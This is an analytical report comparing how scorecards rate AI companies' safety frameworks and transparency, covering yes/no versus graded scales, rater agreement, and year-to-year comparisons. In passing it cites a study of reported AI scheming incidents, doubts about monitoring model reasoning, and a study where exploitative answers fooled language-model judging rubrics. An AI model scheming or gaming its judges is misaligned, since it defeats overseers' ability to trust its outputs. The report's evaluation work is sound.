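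More revisions are likely. Meta says in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* that it is continually refining its risk management and that future versions will reflect this. A scorer can make such changes easier to see by naming the version used for each score and printing the old and new wording together, as Stelling and colleagues do for xAI and Google DeepMind.

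## Scoring documents that exist but are poor

All twelve companies in SaferAI's study had published a safety framework, so each would get a 1 on a yes/no indicator for publication, but SaferAI's scores for the frameworks ranged from 8% to 34%. Even a framework that contains everything a scorer looks for can be a bad plan, for example if the company would act only after a model had become dangerous. Most scorecards measure how much a company has written about a practice, which is easier than judging whether the practice would work.

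### Fulfilment and quality in the Seoul tracker

The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, tried to judge separately whether a company did what it promised and how good the result was. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker appeared around the deadline of 10 February 2025 and covers the sixteen original signatories. According to The Midas Project's home page, it assesses progress on five components of the pledge. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, summarises the tracker's results as six companies fully meeting the commitments, four partly complying and six falling short.

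The tracker also gives letter grades. In a press release, The Midas Project (2025) reported that six companies got an F and that the highest grade, Anthropic's, was a B-. So the six companies that had done everything they promised earned no better than a B-. A reader who saw only the grades couldn't tell whether a low one meant a broken promise or a promise kept badly.

The F grades probably went to the six companies that fell short. METR's later count also leaves six original signatories without a framework, if IBM and Samsung are among those six. In that case, an F mostly means there was no framework to grade, and only the higher grades can be used to compare documents.

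Fulfilment and quality are hard to separate completely because the Seoul text itself sets some standards of quality. It says it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and a vague threshold fails that test. The Midas Project found vague risk thresholds at all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, so a strict scorer could have put none of them in the top category. The tracker seems to set a fairly low bar for fulfilment and account for vagueness in the letter grade instead. This is workable, but a company can then be rated "fully met" even if its thresholds are too vague to meet the text's standard.

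Meta's framework, for example, limited some security protections to what was "commercially practicable". A scorer could treat this as a safeguard the company has set out, as paragraph III requires, or as a promise to protect the model unless protection costs too much.

The Midas Project names Meta, xAI and Mistral among ten companies that did not fulfil every component of the pledge. Stelling and colleagues find that Meta and xAI kept their commitment to publish a framework. They can both be right, since publishing a framework is only part of the pledge. But Mistral had published nothing, so the single count of ten groups companies that have an incomplete document with companies that have none, which makes the three categories that ITU reports more useful.

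xAI's draft from February 2025 was especially weak. As Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported, the draft covered only unspecified future models and did not say how the company would reduce their risks. Wiggers (2025), in *xAI's promised safety report is MIA*, credits that criticism to a blog post by The Midas Project. The draft therefore put no limits on any model that xAI already offered. A scorer who accepted drafts would still have had to give it the point for publication. xAI had set itself a deadline of 10 May for the final version, and missed it.

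A graded scale might not have exposed the problem either, because the draft named specific capability thresholds. A clear threshold can earn credit for clarity even if it applies to no existing model.

### What a score for presence leaves out

On the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a firm that disclosed paying its data workers one cent an hour would get the point for wages, while a firm that paid $20 an hour without disclosing it would not. That is correct for an index of transparency, but anyone who read the scores as a measure of how firms treat their workers would rank these two in the wrong order.

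The table shows how changing the item affects the scores of these firms and of one that pays $20 and says so. The $15 minimum is invented.

| Item | Discloses one cent | Discloses $20 | Pays $20, says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the firm disclose wages? | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| How fully does it disclose them? (graded) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Does public evidence show that it pays at least $15? | 0 | 1 | 0 |

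A graded scale still gives the two disclosures the same score, because they are equally complete. Adding a minimum wage to the item gives them different scores. The firm that discloses nothing still gets zero, because a scorer who relies on public evidence has none to use.

Choosing a minimum for wages is fairly easy because scorers can draw on laws and estimates of living costs. Nobody has a comparable figure for how capable a model should be before its developer adds safeguards. That is probably one reason scorers of safety frameworks tend to ask whether a company has a threshold and how clearly the company states it.

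Stelling and colleagues say they assess whether companies have made commitments, not how good those commitments are. A company could score well for defining capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch dangerous capabilities before release, or for committing to an outside audit even if it then chose an auditor without the necessary expertise or independence. Their method cannot detect either problem. Detecting them would require internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work.

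Meta may be a real case of the first problem. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (December 2025) described Meta's framework as relatively comprehensive but said that the trigger for mitigation was too high and that it was unclear who had the authority to decide. SaferAI had given Meta 27% for risk analysis and evaluation, one point behind OpenAI's leading score, and 41% for risk modelling (working out how a model could lead to harm), where no company scored higher.

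Meta earned that 41% with a framework that usefully sets out threat scenarios for each catastrophe Meta wants to prevent. One describes a model that carries out an entire attack, with no human help, on a large company network with fully updated software and multi-factor authentication. The scenario is specific, but a model that carried out most of the attack and left the rest to a competent criminal could cause much the same damage without matching it. The Institute doesn't say in its short summary whether this was its objection, but the example shows that a threshold can be both specific and too high.

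Low scores are therefore more informative than high ones. Stelling and colleagues chose practices that a company ought to document publicly, so they argue that a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. A high score would not show that the risk management was adequate. This limitation will matter more as scores rise above the current best of 34%.

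Companies may also learn to write for the scorers, since they could add many of the sentences SaferAI suggests without changing what their staff do. Stelling and colleagues accept that public assessment may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. The suggestions are still worth publishing, because a company that adopts one in bad faith has at least made a promise that outsiders can hold it to.

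### Why detail can earn too much

SaferAI's level descriptions repeatedly refer to the amount of information, from "limited information" at 25% to "comprehensive detail" at 90%. A company that writes more has more chances to satisfy these descriptions, even if its plan is no better.

Suppose one company writes a single sentence saying that it will not release any model with more than a one in 10,000 chance of contributing to a thousand deaths. Another writes four pages on how its committees weigh severity, likelihood and benefits, but never sets a limit. The single sentence is a much stronger commitment, but it doesn't discuss the "nuances and edge cases" that the description for 90% requires, so a scorer who followed the wording closely might give it only 75%.

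The checklists reduce this risk. The risk tolerance checklist requires an actual limit, so the four pages should score poorly however thorough they are. Length is more likely to help on criteria about processes, where the scorer is mostly looking for a description of the process.

A framework can also be detailed without explaining its choices. OpenAI and Meta both list criteria that a risk must meet before their frameworks cover it, such as being plausible, severe and measurable. Stelling and colleagues point out that neither company explains why the risks it left out fail those criteria, so the list is useful but does little to explain why a particular risk is missing.

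SaferAI removed one advantage of length by scoring only the frameworks, which are mostly short. The twelve frameworks total a little over 100 pages, or about nine pages each, while SaferAI's reasons and suggestions total more than 100,000 words, or about 130 words per score. Comparing each company's score with the length of its framework would be a simple check for any remaining advantage, although a correlation wouldn't prove that length raised the scores, because longer frameworks may also be better.

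### Evidence from environmental reports

Accounting researchers faced the same problem decades earlier, when companies began to describe their environmental record in their annual reports. *An Evaluation of Environmental Disclosures Made in Corporate Annual Reports* (Wiseman, 1982) scored 26 large American companies in polluting industries on 18 items. An item earned 3 points if the company gave figures, 2 if it gave specific information without figures, 1 if it mentioned the subject in general terms and 0 if it said nothing. Like SaferAI's scale, this one gives more credit for specific information.

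Wiseman then compared the scores with an outside organisation's rankings of the companies' environmental performance, and found no relationship between the fullness of a company's report and its actual performance.

Patten (2002), in *The Relation Between Environmental Performance and Environmental Disclosure*, argued that Wiseman and others had used poor samples and weak measures of performance, and had not allowed for other influences on how much companies disclose. Patten studied 131 American companies, measured their performance by their toxic emissions relative to their size, and controlled for size and industry. This time there was a relationship. The heavier polluters disclosed more, probably because companies under public pressure have more to explain, so fuller reports were not evidence of better conduct.

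*Revisiting the Relation Between Environmental Performance and Environmental Disclosure* (Clarkson, Li and colleagues, 2008) found the opposite. It studied 191 companies in the five most polluting American industries, using an index that gave most weight to disclosures a poor performer would find hard to imitate. Cleaner companies scored higher. The samples and years also differed, so the index may not fully explain the opposite result. Still, the finding suggests that what a scorer gives credit for matters more than whether the scale has two levels or four.

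Stelling and colleagues say that closing the gap between the median framework and the best practices in use could make AI substantially safer, assuming that better frameworks go with lower risk. The environmental research is a reason to test that assumption, but doing so will be much harder for AI. Researchers could measure toxic emissions, while the catastrophes that safety frameworks address have not happened. A scorer could still borrow the idea behind Clarkson and colleagues' index and give more weight to statements that would be hard to fake, such as a named outside auditor with published findings.

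### Asking experts to judge

The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts whether each company's practices are good enough. For the July 2026 edition of its index, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains. Most of the evidence came from public sources, such as system cards, company policies, news reports and test results. The institute also sent the companies a survey of 35 questions about matters they rarely disclose. Five companies replied, and xAI did not reply for the first time since the index began.

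Seven reviewers, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Sharon Li and the governance researcher Robert Trager, graded the companies. Each reviewer graded only the domains that matched their expertise and gave each company one letter grade per domain. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get each domain score, then averaged the six domain scores to get a company's overall score.

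One domain covers published safety frameworks, and its four indicators match SaferAI's four dimensions. Another domain, risk assessment, covers the tests that companies have carried out. Readers can therefore see when a company has a good framework but does badly on testing, or the reverse. The table shows the five companies whose published frameworks both SaferAI and the Institute's panel graded.

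| Company | SaferAI: framework | Panel: safety frameworks | Panel: risk assessment | Panel: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | D- | F |

The panel ranked the frameworks in the same order as SaferAI, except that it put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. The agreement is less meaningful than it looks because SaferAI supplied the indicators and much of the underlying evidence. Several frameworks had also changed between the two rankings.

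Panel members can make judgements that SaferAI's method leaves out. For example, the Institute's report calls xAI's thresholds effectively non-binding and recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the company's internal safety group. Reviewers also questioned whether studying a model's internal workings or monitoring its written reasoning would keep people safe, arguing that "detection is not prevention". A company couldn't answer that objection by describing its plan more fully.

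A reviewer can also decide that one flaw undermines everything else. If a company's leaders can ignore every threshold, it may not matter much how carefully the company chose them. In a weighted average of 65 criteria, such a flaw lowers the score by a point or two. A reviewer with no fixed weights can lower the grade for the whole domain. The panel's reviewers were free to do this for the weakened pause commitments they criticised.

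The main drawback is that outsiders cannot retrace a grade. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, and without fixed weights nobody can work out how much any indicator contributed. A company with a C for its framework can read the panel's recommendations, but it cannot find out which weakness lowered its grade the most. SaferAI's method is much better in this respect, because anyone who disagrees with a score can change it and recalculate the total.

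Expert judgement also brings in considerations that some readers would leave out. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failing grades and noted that self-governance and information-sharing are less prominent norms in Chinese corporate culture and that China already regulates advanced AI. The 2026 reviewers received a summary of Chinese regulation with the evidence, and some companies without a framework got a D- for frameworks instead of an F. Making an allowance for regulation is reasonable when judging how safely a company operates but confusing when judging what it has published, and readers cannot separate the allowance from an averaged grade.

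The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that giving them discretion makes full consistency harder to achieve. The institute gave reviewers absolute standards for each letter grade so that they would not simply rank the companies against one another. It listed relevant laws as background, but told reviewers to use their own judgement and not to treat the list as a rubric.

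The letter grades also lose some detail. The Institute appears to round down, so Anthropic's 2.66 became a C+ although a B- starts at 2.7. xAI failed with 0.65, while 0.7 would have been a D-. If all seven reviewers graded a domain and three of them raised xAI from an F to a D- in it, xAI's overall score would rise by 0.05, about what it needed for a D- overall. Readers should use the numerical scores, which the Institute publishes next to the letters.

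The overall grade is also a poor measure of how well companies kept their Seoul commitments. Safety frameworks account for only a sixth of the grade. The indicator for the Seoul commitments is one of ten under information sharing, so if a reviewer weighted those ten equally, it would make up less than 2% of the grade.

### The release of Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the usual document on a model and its test results. Stelling and colleagues use the release as an example of poor follow-through, because xAI's framework includes a commitment to share evaluation results.

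The timing weakens the charge only a little. The final framework did not come out until August, so a defender could say that no finished promise was yet in force. But the company was already two months past its own deadline for finishing the framework, and paragraph VII of the Seoul commitments contains a separate promise of public reporting.

Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4's results on tests of hacking ability exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft. xAI removed those thresholds from the final August version. The removal doesn't show xAI's motive, but a scorer who read only the August version would not know that the thresholds had existed or that a model had exceeded them.

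SaferAI scores frameworks at face value, so the missing model card did not count against xAI. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may overrate companies with detailed commitments and poor follow-through, and underrate companies with strong internal practices and little documentation. They say outsiders cannot tell which companies these are without independent audits.

The Future of Life Institute's index is broad enough to include conduct, so its panel could have taken the release into account, but the summer 2025 edition closed in early July and did not cover it. A reader who looked up xAI in the weeks after the release would have found a grade that did not reflect it. By December, the institute was reporting that xAI had formalised its framework and added quantitative thresholds, though these covered few risks and did not specify what would happen if they were breached.

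A yes/no indicator works well for missing or late model cards. A card is either available on the model's release date or it isn't, so two scorers should rarely disagree. The indicator would also need to list what the card must contain, such as test results for every risk the company's framework covers. Otherwise a company could pass by publishing an almost empty document on time.

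## Agreement between scorers and comparison over time

A few items are easy to score, such as whether a company published a model card on time, but most need some judgement. If two careful people would score the same evidence differently, a company's total depends partly on who scored it. A change in the total is then hard to interpret, because it could reflect a change in the company, the scorers or the method.

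### Correcting agreement for chance

In the 2023 transparency index, the two researchers who scored each company agreed on 85.2% of the 1,000 scores. Two people who guessed would also agree fairly often, since there are only two possible answers. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Bommasani and colleagues report a kappa of 0.67 for 2023, which implies this level of chance agreement:

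(0.852 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67) ≈ 0.55

Two scorers who each said "yes" at random a third of the time would agree on about 55% of items, both saying yes on 11% and no on 44%. They would disagree on about 450 of the 1,000 scores. The researchers disagreed on 148, usually because one of them had overlooked a disclosure or read a definition differently.

The table adds the two later editions and the White House scorecard. Only the first kappa is published. The others are estimates that assume each scorer said yes at a rate equal to the scorecard's average score (for 2025, the average before companies responded).

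| Scorecard | Scores | Disagreements | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency index, 2023 | 1,000 | 148 | 85.2% | 0.67 |
| Transparency index, 2024 | 1,400 | 206 | 85.3% | about 0.70 |
| Transparency index, 2025 | 1,300 | 138 | 89.4% | about 0.75 |
| White House commitments | 480 | 117 | 75.6% | about 0.5 |

Scorers agreed clearly less often on the White House scorecard than on the index, although it had the same yes/no format, a similar procedure and some of the same researchers. Its indicators are verbatim excerpts from the pledge, and Wang and colleagues identify the pledge's ambiguous wording as a core source of disagreement. They wrote more specific criteria as disagreements came up. A yes/no format therefore does not produce agreement by itself, and the index's scorers probably agreed more often because they had definitions written for scoring.

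The 2025 index had about 11 disagreements between scorers per company. If a coin toss had settled each one, a company's total would typically have moved by between one and two points out of 100. The White House scorecard had about seven disagreements per company on only 30 indicators, so coin tosses would typically have moved a score by four or five percentage points. Discussion is surely better than a coin toss, but Google's lead of one indicator over Microsoft on that scorecard is still too small to show a real difference between the two companies.

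Kappa can mislead when nearly every company gets the same score. All twelve companies in SaferAI's study have published a framework. If one scorer passed all twelve on an indicator for publication and another passed eleven, they would agree on 92% of the scores, but chance agreement would also be 92%, so kappa would be zero. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026), two groups of people rated medical conversations. On one measure, 97% of their scores were identical, but kappa was −0.01 because almost every conversation got full marks. A scorecard should therefore include the raw agreement rate as well as kappa.

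High agreement also doesn't show that the scores are right. Two scorers who both miss a disclosure will agree on a zero. The 2025 edition of the index had the best agreement so far, but its scores rose by almost ten points on average after companies responded. Both scorers belonged to the team that ran the index, so they may have shared an understanding of the indicators that an outsider would not get from the written definitions. In the 2024 edition, Bommasani and colleagues raise the possibility of using scorers from outside the team, which would be a stricter test.

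### Disagreement on a graded scale

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike. On SaferAI's scale, a 25% against a 50% would count as heavily as a 0% against a 100%. Weighted kappa gives larger disagreements a larger penalty:

weighted κ = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)

In the most common version, which *Scheming in the wild* (2026) uses to compare ratings of reported AI incidents, the penalty is the square of the distance between the two scores. Scores one level apart get a penalty of 1, scores two levels apart get 4, and scores at opposite ends of a seven-level scale get 36.

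SaferAI's levels are unevenly spaced, so it would make more sense to measure the distance between two scorers' ratings in percentage points. A disagreement between 25% and 50% would then get about six times the penalty of one between 0% and 10%, because it can change a company's total more.

The choice of statistic can decide which format looks more reliable. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), two people rated the same 100 language model outputs and agreed on 76% of them. Ordinary kappa rose from 0.56 to 0.68 when the researchers reduced the ratings to two categories, which seems to favour a yes/no format. But weighted kappa on the original ratings was 0.81, because most of the disagreements were small.

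*IndicSafeEval* (2026) similarly found that a language model agreed with human raters more closely on whether a response was safe than on a five-point scale of harm, with kappas between 0.81 and 0.84 for the safe/unsafe judgment. If the paper used unweighted kappa throughout, some of that improvement comes from merging categories, because ratings of 4 and 5 count as a disagreement on the five-point scale but as agreement when both are classed as unsafe.

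SaferAI's scores can't be compared with any of these figures because Stelling and colleagues give no agreement rate or kappa in their account of the method, and their procedure would not have produced one. A single researcher initially scored each criterion, then two others reviewed the scores and revised them with the team until disagreements were minimal. Reviewers who can see a score and the reasons for it are likely to accept it more often than they would have chosen it themselves, so the small number of remaining disagreements is weak evidence of how often independent scorers would have disagreed. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between 25% and 50% is not always sharp and that reasonable people might disagree about it.

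Publishing the reasons for all 780 scores partly makes up for this. A reader can calculate the missing statistic by rescoring a sample, but would have to do so before looking at SaferAI's answers.

Without a statistic for agreement between scorers, readers have to guess the likely error in the totals. If each score were typically off by 12 points, about half a level in the middle of the scale, and the errors were independent, the average of 65 equally weighted criteria would typically be off by about 1.5 points, and the gap between two companies by about two. An error of that size could easily reverse the order of Anthropic and OpenAI, or of Meta and Google DeepMind, which are one point apart. It would be very unlikely to close the ten-point gap between Anthropic and G42.

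Errors in the same direction do not average out. If the researcher who first scored governance was more generous than the one who scored the other dimensions, that could partly explain why governance has the highest peer ceiling. The reviewers checked that scores were consistent across companies, which would not reveal such a difference between scorers. Such generosity should affect the ranking of companies less, since the same person scored all twelve companies on any given criterion.

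### What a yes/no score loses

Yes/no scores contain less information than maturity scores, even if they are more consistent. Jacob Cohen calculated the loss in 1983. If two variables are normally distributed and one is split at its median into high and low, their correlation falls to about 80% of its original value, so a correlation of 0.50 becomes about 0.40.

The loss grows as the split moves away from the middle. If only one company in ten passes, the multiplier falls to just under 0.6. An indicator that every company passes, or that none does, adds nothing to a comparison between them. In the 2025 index, for instance, every company published its terms of use, and none disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

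Cohen's figure also gives a rough idea of how consistent a graded scale must be to justify its extra levels. If two scorers' graded ratings correlate at 0.64 and their errors are independent, each rating correlates with the company's true position at the square root of 0.64, or 0.80. A yes/no score split at the median would do equally well only if the scorers made no mistakes. Real yes/no scores contain mistakes, so a graded scale could be less consistent than this and still be more informative. These numbers are only a guide, since a dozen AI companies hardly form a normal distribution.

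Reducing a rating to yes or no doesn't remove the scorer's uncertainty about the evidence. If the scorer is equally unsure in both formats, the graded rating always keeps more information. The case for yes/no indicators therefore depends on whether a narrow definition makes the judgement easier. It clearly does for "Does the company release its test code?" and probably doesn't for "Protect children".

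The usual reply is that a sum of many yes/no items is itself a graded score. Wang and colleagues argue that a larger number of small indicators can be combined into a more complex scheme. This works if the items differ in difficulty, so that companies at different levels pass different numbers of them. Wan and colleagues report that, of the index's 30 indicators about the model itself in 2025, at most three of the 13 companies passed each of eight indicators, at least nine passed each of another seven, and between four and eight passed each of the remaining 15. The total can therefore separate weak, middling and strong companies.

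A set of yes/no indicators works badly if all the items set about the same standard. A company slightly above that standard would pass nearly every item and a company slightly below it would fail nearly every item, however many there were. Items that repeat each other have the same problem, since an indicator that always gives the same answer as another adds no information.

Adding up yes/no scores also doesn't recover detail about a single commitment. The index has one indicator for risk thresholds, so a company gets 0 or 1 for them whatever its total is. The White House scorecard has two indicators for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, so a company can score only 0%, 50% or 100%. Yes/no scoring leaves out fairly little of what readers need to compare companies overall, but it may leave out most of what they want to know about one commitment.

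### Language models as scorers

Language models could make it much cheaper to get a second or third score. For the 2025 index, a language model searched for evidence, but people did the scoring. Most published tests of models as scorers use other kinds of text, so they offer only indirect evidence of how well models would score company safety frameworks.

In *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives*, Semitsu, Kiribuchi and Zenitani (2026) had five models compare a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute with nine other policy documents, mostly from governments and international bodies. For each pair of documents, the models rated similarity on 15 topics from 0 to 5. Three experts did the same for two of the nine pairs.

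The experts largely agreed with one another. The models' ratings differed from the experts' by one to two points on average, which is a lot on a six-level scale. The size of the difference depended more on which model did the rating than on which expert it was compared with. Semitsu and colleagues recommend combining several models instead of relying on one.

This test was easier than scoring a framework in one respect, because another model had already extracted the relevant passages. The experts also saw the models' summaries, which may have made their ratings more alike. But all five models were open-weight and well below the best available, so a stronger one might do considerably better.

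In *Scheming in the wild*, two experts rated social media posts about AI incidents, with a weighted kappa of 0.70 between them. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.77 against the experts' consensus. That is about as good as another expert, which is impressive for a task that requires judgement. A third expert as consistent as the first two would be expected to score about 0.76 against the consensus, rather than 0.70, because a consensus of two people contains less error than either person's ratings.

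Partial compliance may be particularly hard to score consistently. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three language models with experts who judged whether a text met each item in a rubric. When the experts said an item was not met, the models agreed 89% to 98% of the time, but they were stricter than the experts about what counted as meeting it. According to the paper, this is likely because the models interpreted partial fulfilment differently. If a scorecard replaced its human scorers with such a model, companies' scores could fall even if the companies had not changed.

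### Comparing one year with the next

The transparency index's average fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but the index changed a great deal between the two editions. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 came from modifying, splitting or merging old ones, and only nine were unchanged. Some of the companies were also different, and fewer companies wrote their own reports.

The effect of the last two changes can be estimated from the companies' individual scores.

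| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

Almost two thirds of the fall came from changes in which companies were scored. The five companies that left after 2024 had averaged 63, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 22. Anthropic and Mistral account for much of the rest. Both wrote their own reports in 2024, but the index's team wrote them in 2025, and Mistral's score fell by 37 points.

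The small change in the last row combines gains and losses among the seven companies. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while the other five all lost points, including 29 for Meta and 14 for OpenAI. It is reasonable to say that transparency fell at most of these companies, but the 17-point figure greatly exaggerates the decline.

Revisions to the indicators may account for some of the remaining changes in scores. Several indicators became stricter, which would lower scores, but others became easier to meet. For example, a company now has to disclose only its five largest sources of each type of data. A company that lacks a piece of information, such as its energy use, also gets the point if it says so and names the supplier that has it. The average scores don't show whether the stricter or the easier indicators had more effect.

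The safest comparison uses the nine unchanged indicators and the nine companies that appear in both editions. Wan and colleagues found that some companies had clearly become less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. In 2025, neither disclosed the same information about its newer model, a change that new definitions cannot explain.

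A score can fall for more than one reason. Mistral lost the point for releasing its model's weights because the 2024 edition scored Mistral 7B, an open model, and the 2025 edition scored Mistral Medium 3, a closed one. The drop partly reflects a change in the company's approach and partly the choice of which model to score.

A yes/no score can also hide a decline in detail. AI21 Labs once listed the hardware it used as 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips. For its next model, it said "about 1,500 processors", split roughly 60:40. The second answer was less precise but earned the same score. A graded scale might have recorded the difference if the scorers had thought it was worth a whole level.

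The average score rose by 21 points between 2023 and 2024. The indicators and passing bars stayed the same, but companies began submitting their own reports. Information that companies first published during the process contributed 14.2 points to the 2024 average.

The public gained information it had not had before, but this is weaker evidence that companies had become more open by choice, since they disclosed most of it because somebody asked. Companies in their second year on the index averaged only one point more than those in their first, so the new reporting method probably explains more of the rise than practice with the index does.

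The reporting method still affects scores. In 2025 the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six whose reports Wan and colleagues compiled averaged 25. The team looked separately at six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as a change log, which they could find without a company's help. The companies that wrote their own reports passed an average of 4.6 of these, and the others passed 3.5. This suggests that the companies without their own reports were less open, but by less than the total scores imply.

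SaferAI's scores from 2024 and 2025 are hard to compare. Anthropic scored 2.2 out of 5 (44%) in 2024 and 34% in the 2025 assessment by Stelling and colleagues. Between the two, SaferAI changed the scale, added governance and stopped counting documents other than the safety framework. A company could therefore lose credit for a practice it still followed if it had described that practice only in a research paper. xAI's rise from 0 to 16% is easier to interpret, but only because it is known to have published a framework in between.

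Stelling and colleagues now intend to keep their method fixed so that later scores are comparable. When they compared xAI's draft with its final framework, the criteria and type of evidence were the same, so the final version's lower scores for auditing and emergency procedures can be attributed to the new wording. These scores show that xAI promised less in both areas, but they don't measure its practices.

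A group that has to change its method could still compare scores over time by applying the new criteria to the old documents. This would be fairly easy for safety frameworks, because Zhu and METR keep track of earlier versions. It would be harder for the transparency index, because rescoring would require answers to questions that nobody asked in 2024.

### How companies respond to scoring

The effect of contesting a score on the index depends on what companies are allowed to submit. In 2023 they could cite only information already public on the cut-off date, and they had to show that the team had made a mistake. The eight companies that objected gained only 1.25 points on average, which gives some idea of how many mistakes they could prove.

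In 2025, companies could also update their disclosures, and the average score rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19, the most of any company. A small part of the increase came from the team applying some criteria more consistently after seeing the responses.

Letting companies respond to their initial scores makes the scores more accurate for those that reply, but it can distort comparisons with those that don't. Anthropic and DeepSeek had not written reports but still responded to the team's initial scores, whereas a company that doesn't respond keeps any zero it could have corrected. Stelling and colleagues describe no similar stage for SaferAI's scores, which treats companies more equally but leaves more of the error-checking to readers.

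Companies can also decline to take part. Fourteen developers submitted reports in 2024, but only seven of the 23 the team approached did so in 2025. One company said it was too busy, another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for a business that sells to other businesses, and a third said it did not see itself as an AI developer. If an index scored only volunteers, companies that expected a low score could raise the average by leaving. The team reduced this problem by also scoring six important companies that had not submitted reports.

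Scoring can improve what companies disclose. Wang and colleagues found that 11 of 16 companies published nothing about how they protected their model weights. A year later, eight of the 13 companies in the index disclosed their measures against theft. The two groups of companies differ, but Wan and colleagues attribute some of the new disclosures to the index.

Companies can also learn from the index what a good answer looks like. In 2025 the index provided an example answer for each indicator for the first time, and IBM, which scored 95, followed the format of the examples in almost all of its answers. IBM was writing for the scorer, but this did the public no obvious harm, because the answers contained real information, including an estimate that its model had cost $10 million to build.

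The danger is greater where a company can satisfy the scorer with words alone. *PReMISE* (2026), a study by Amazon's AGI group, tested rubrics that language models use to judge written answers and found that a rubric could produce high agreement between judges and still be easy to exploit. When the researchers refined the rubric, the share of exploitative answers that got high scores fell from 46% to 36%, while agreement between the judges barely changed. Measuring agreement alone would have missed both the problem and the improvement. Safety frameworks are a different kind of text, but a company that knows the criteria could add the expected sentences, and both scorers would give it credit.

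The two formats reward this effort differently. With a yes/no indicator, a company has good reason to do just enough to meet the threshold, because it gains nothing by going further and loses nothing if it later discloses less but still meets the threshold, as AI21 Labs did. The benefit is that everyone knows what the threshold is, so if it is well set, a company has to make a worthwhile change to earn the point.

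A graded scale still gives companies some reward for further improvement, but how much depends on the spacing of the levels. On SaferAI's scale, a company gains 50 points on a criterion by rising two levels from 25% to 75%, but only 25 points by rising the last two levels to 100%. If each level takes similar effort, a company does best by bringing many practices up to a good standard and perfecting none of them. That seems a sensible priority for most practices, though less so for security against theft. The middle levels also have the least precise descriptions, so companies can most easily argue for a higher score where the gains are largest.

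Changing the indicators from time to time makes it harder for companies to prepare answers that satisfy only the scorers, but it also makes scores harder to compare over time. A scorecard could keep a core of unchanged items and replace the others, though a core of nine items out of 100 is small. Scoring nine companies on those nine items gives 81 scores, and at the 2025 rate of disagreement, the two scorers would have differed on eight or nine of them.

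## Combining yes/no checks with graded levels

A scorecard can combine the two formats by allowing a middle answer between yes and no, or by turning the answers to a set of yes/no questions into a level. Organisations that rate human rights policies, industrial processes and cybersecurity have used such designs for years, and most of their rules would also work for safety commitments.

### Adding a middle answer

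Ranking Digital Rights, a research initiative, scores internet and telecoms companies on how well they protect users' privacy and freedom of expression. It has 58 indicators, each made up of several smaller questions called elements. A researcher answers yes, partial or no for each element, and these answers earn 100, 50 or 0 points. The indicator's score is the average across its elements, so a company with one yes, two partials and one no scores 50 on that indicator. The average excludes elements that do not apply to the company.

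In an early version of the method, Ranking Digital Rights (2014) scored one indicator, on human rights impact assessments, by counting how many of six elements a company's assessments included. Six earned the label "comprehensive", five "strong", four "good", two or three "partial" and one "weak". The later version instead uses "partial" for a single element that a company has only partly met.

A company that half-meets every element would be rated either "comprehensive" or "none" under the 2014 count, but would score 50 under the later rule. Counting works well only if the elements are small enough that companies rarely half-meet them.

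The elements can be worth different amounts. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *DIB 2020 Scoring guidelines* (2020), for a benchmark of technology companies, give each element a set number of points, for a total of 0 to 2 on each of 16 indicators. A scorecard of safety promises could likewise give more points for a threshold than for an explanation of it. The benchmark's first edition also asked companies for some figures but gave credit just for having them, regardless of their values, so that companies could get used to reporting them before the values affected their scores.

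A middle answer needs one boundary to separate it from "no" and another to separate it from "yes". ISO/IEC 33020, the international standard for rating processes, has four ratings and sets the boundaries between them as percentages. The last column of the table shows where SaferAI's seven levels would fall among these ratings.

| ISO rating | Extent of achievement | SaferAI's levels in this band |
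|---|---|---|
| Not achieved | 0% to 15% | 0%, 10% |
| Partially achieved | Over 15%, up to 50% | 25%, 50% |
| Largely achieved | Over 50%, up to 85% | 75% |
| Fully achieved | Over 85% | 90%, 100% |

The percentages are usually an assessor's judgment of how far a process achieves its purpose, not a measurement, because there is nothing to count. The bands mainly help assessors use the same words to mean the same things. For example, "largely" means more than halfway.

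The ISO bands would merge SaferAI's 25% and 50% levels, whose boundary Stelling and colleagues single out as unclear. Scorers would probably agree more often. But a framework with a few sparse sentences on a practice would get the same rating as one with a structured plan that has important gaps, and many current frameworks differ in this way.

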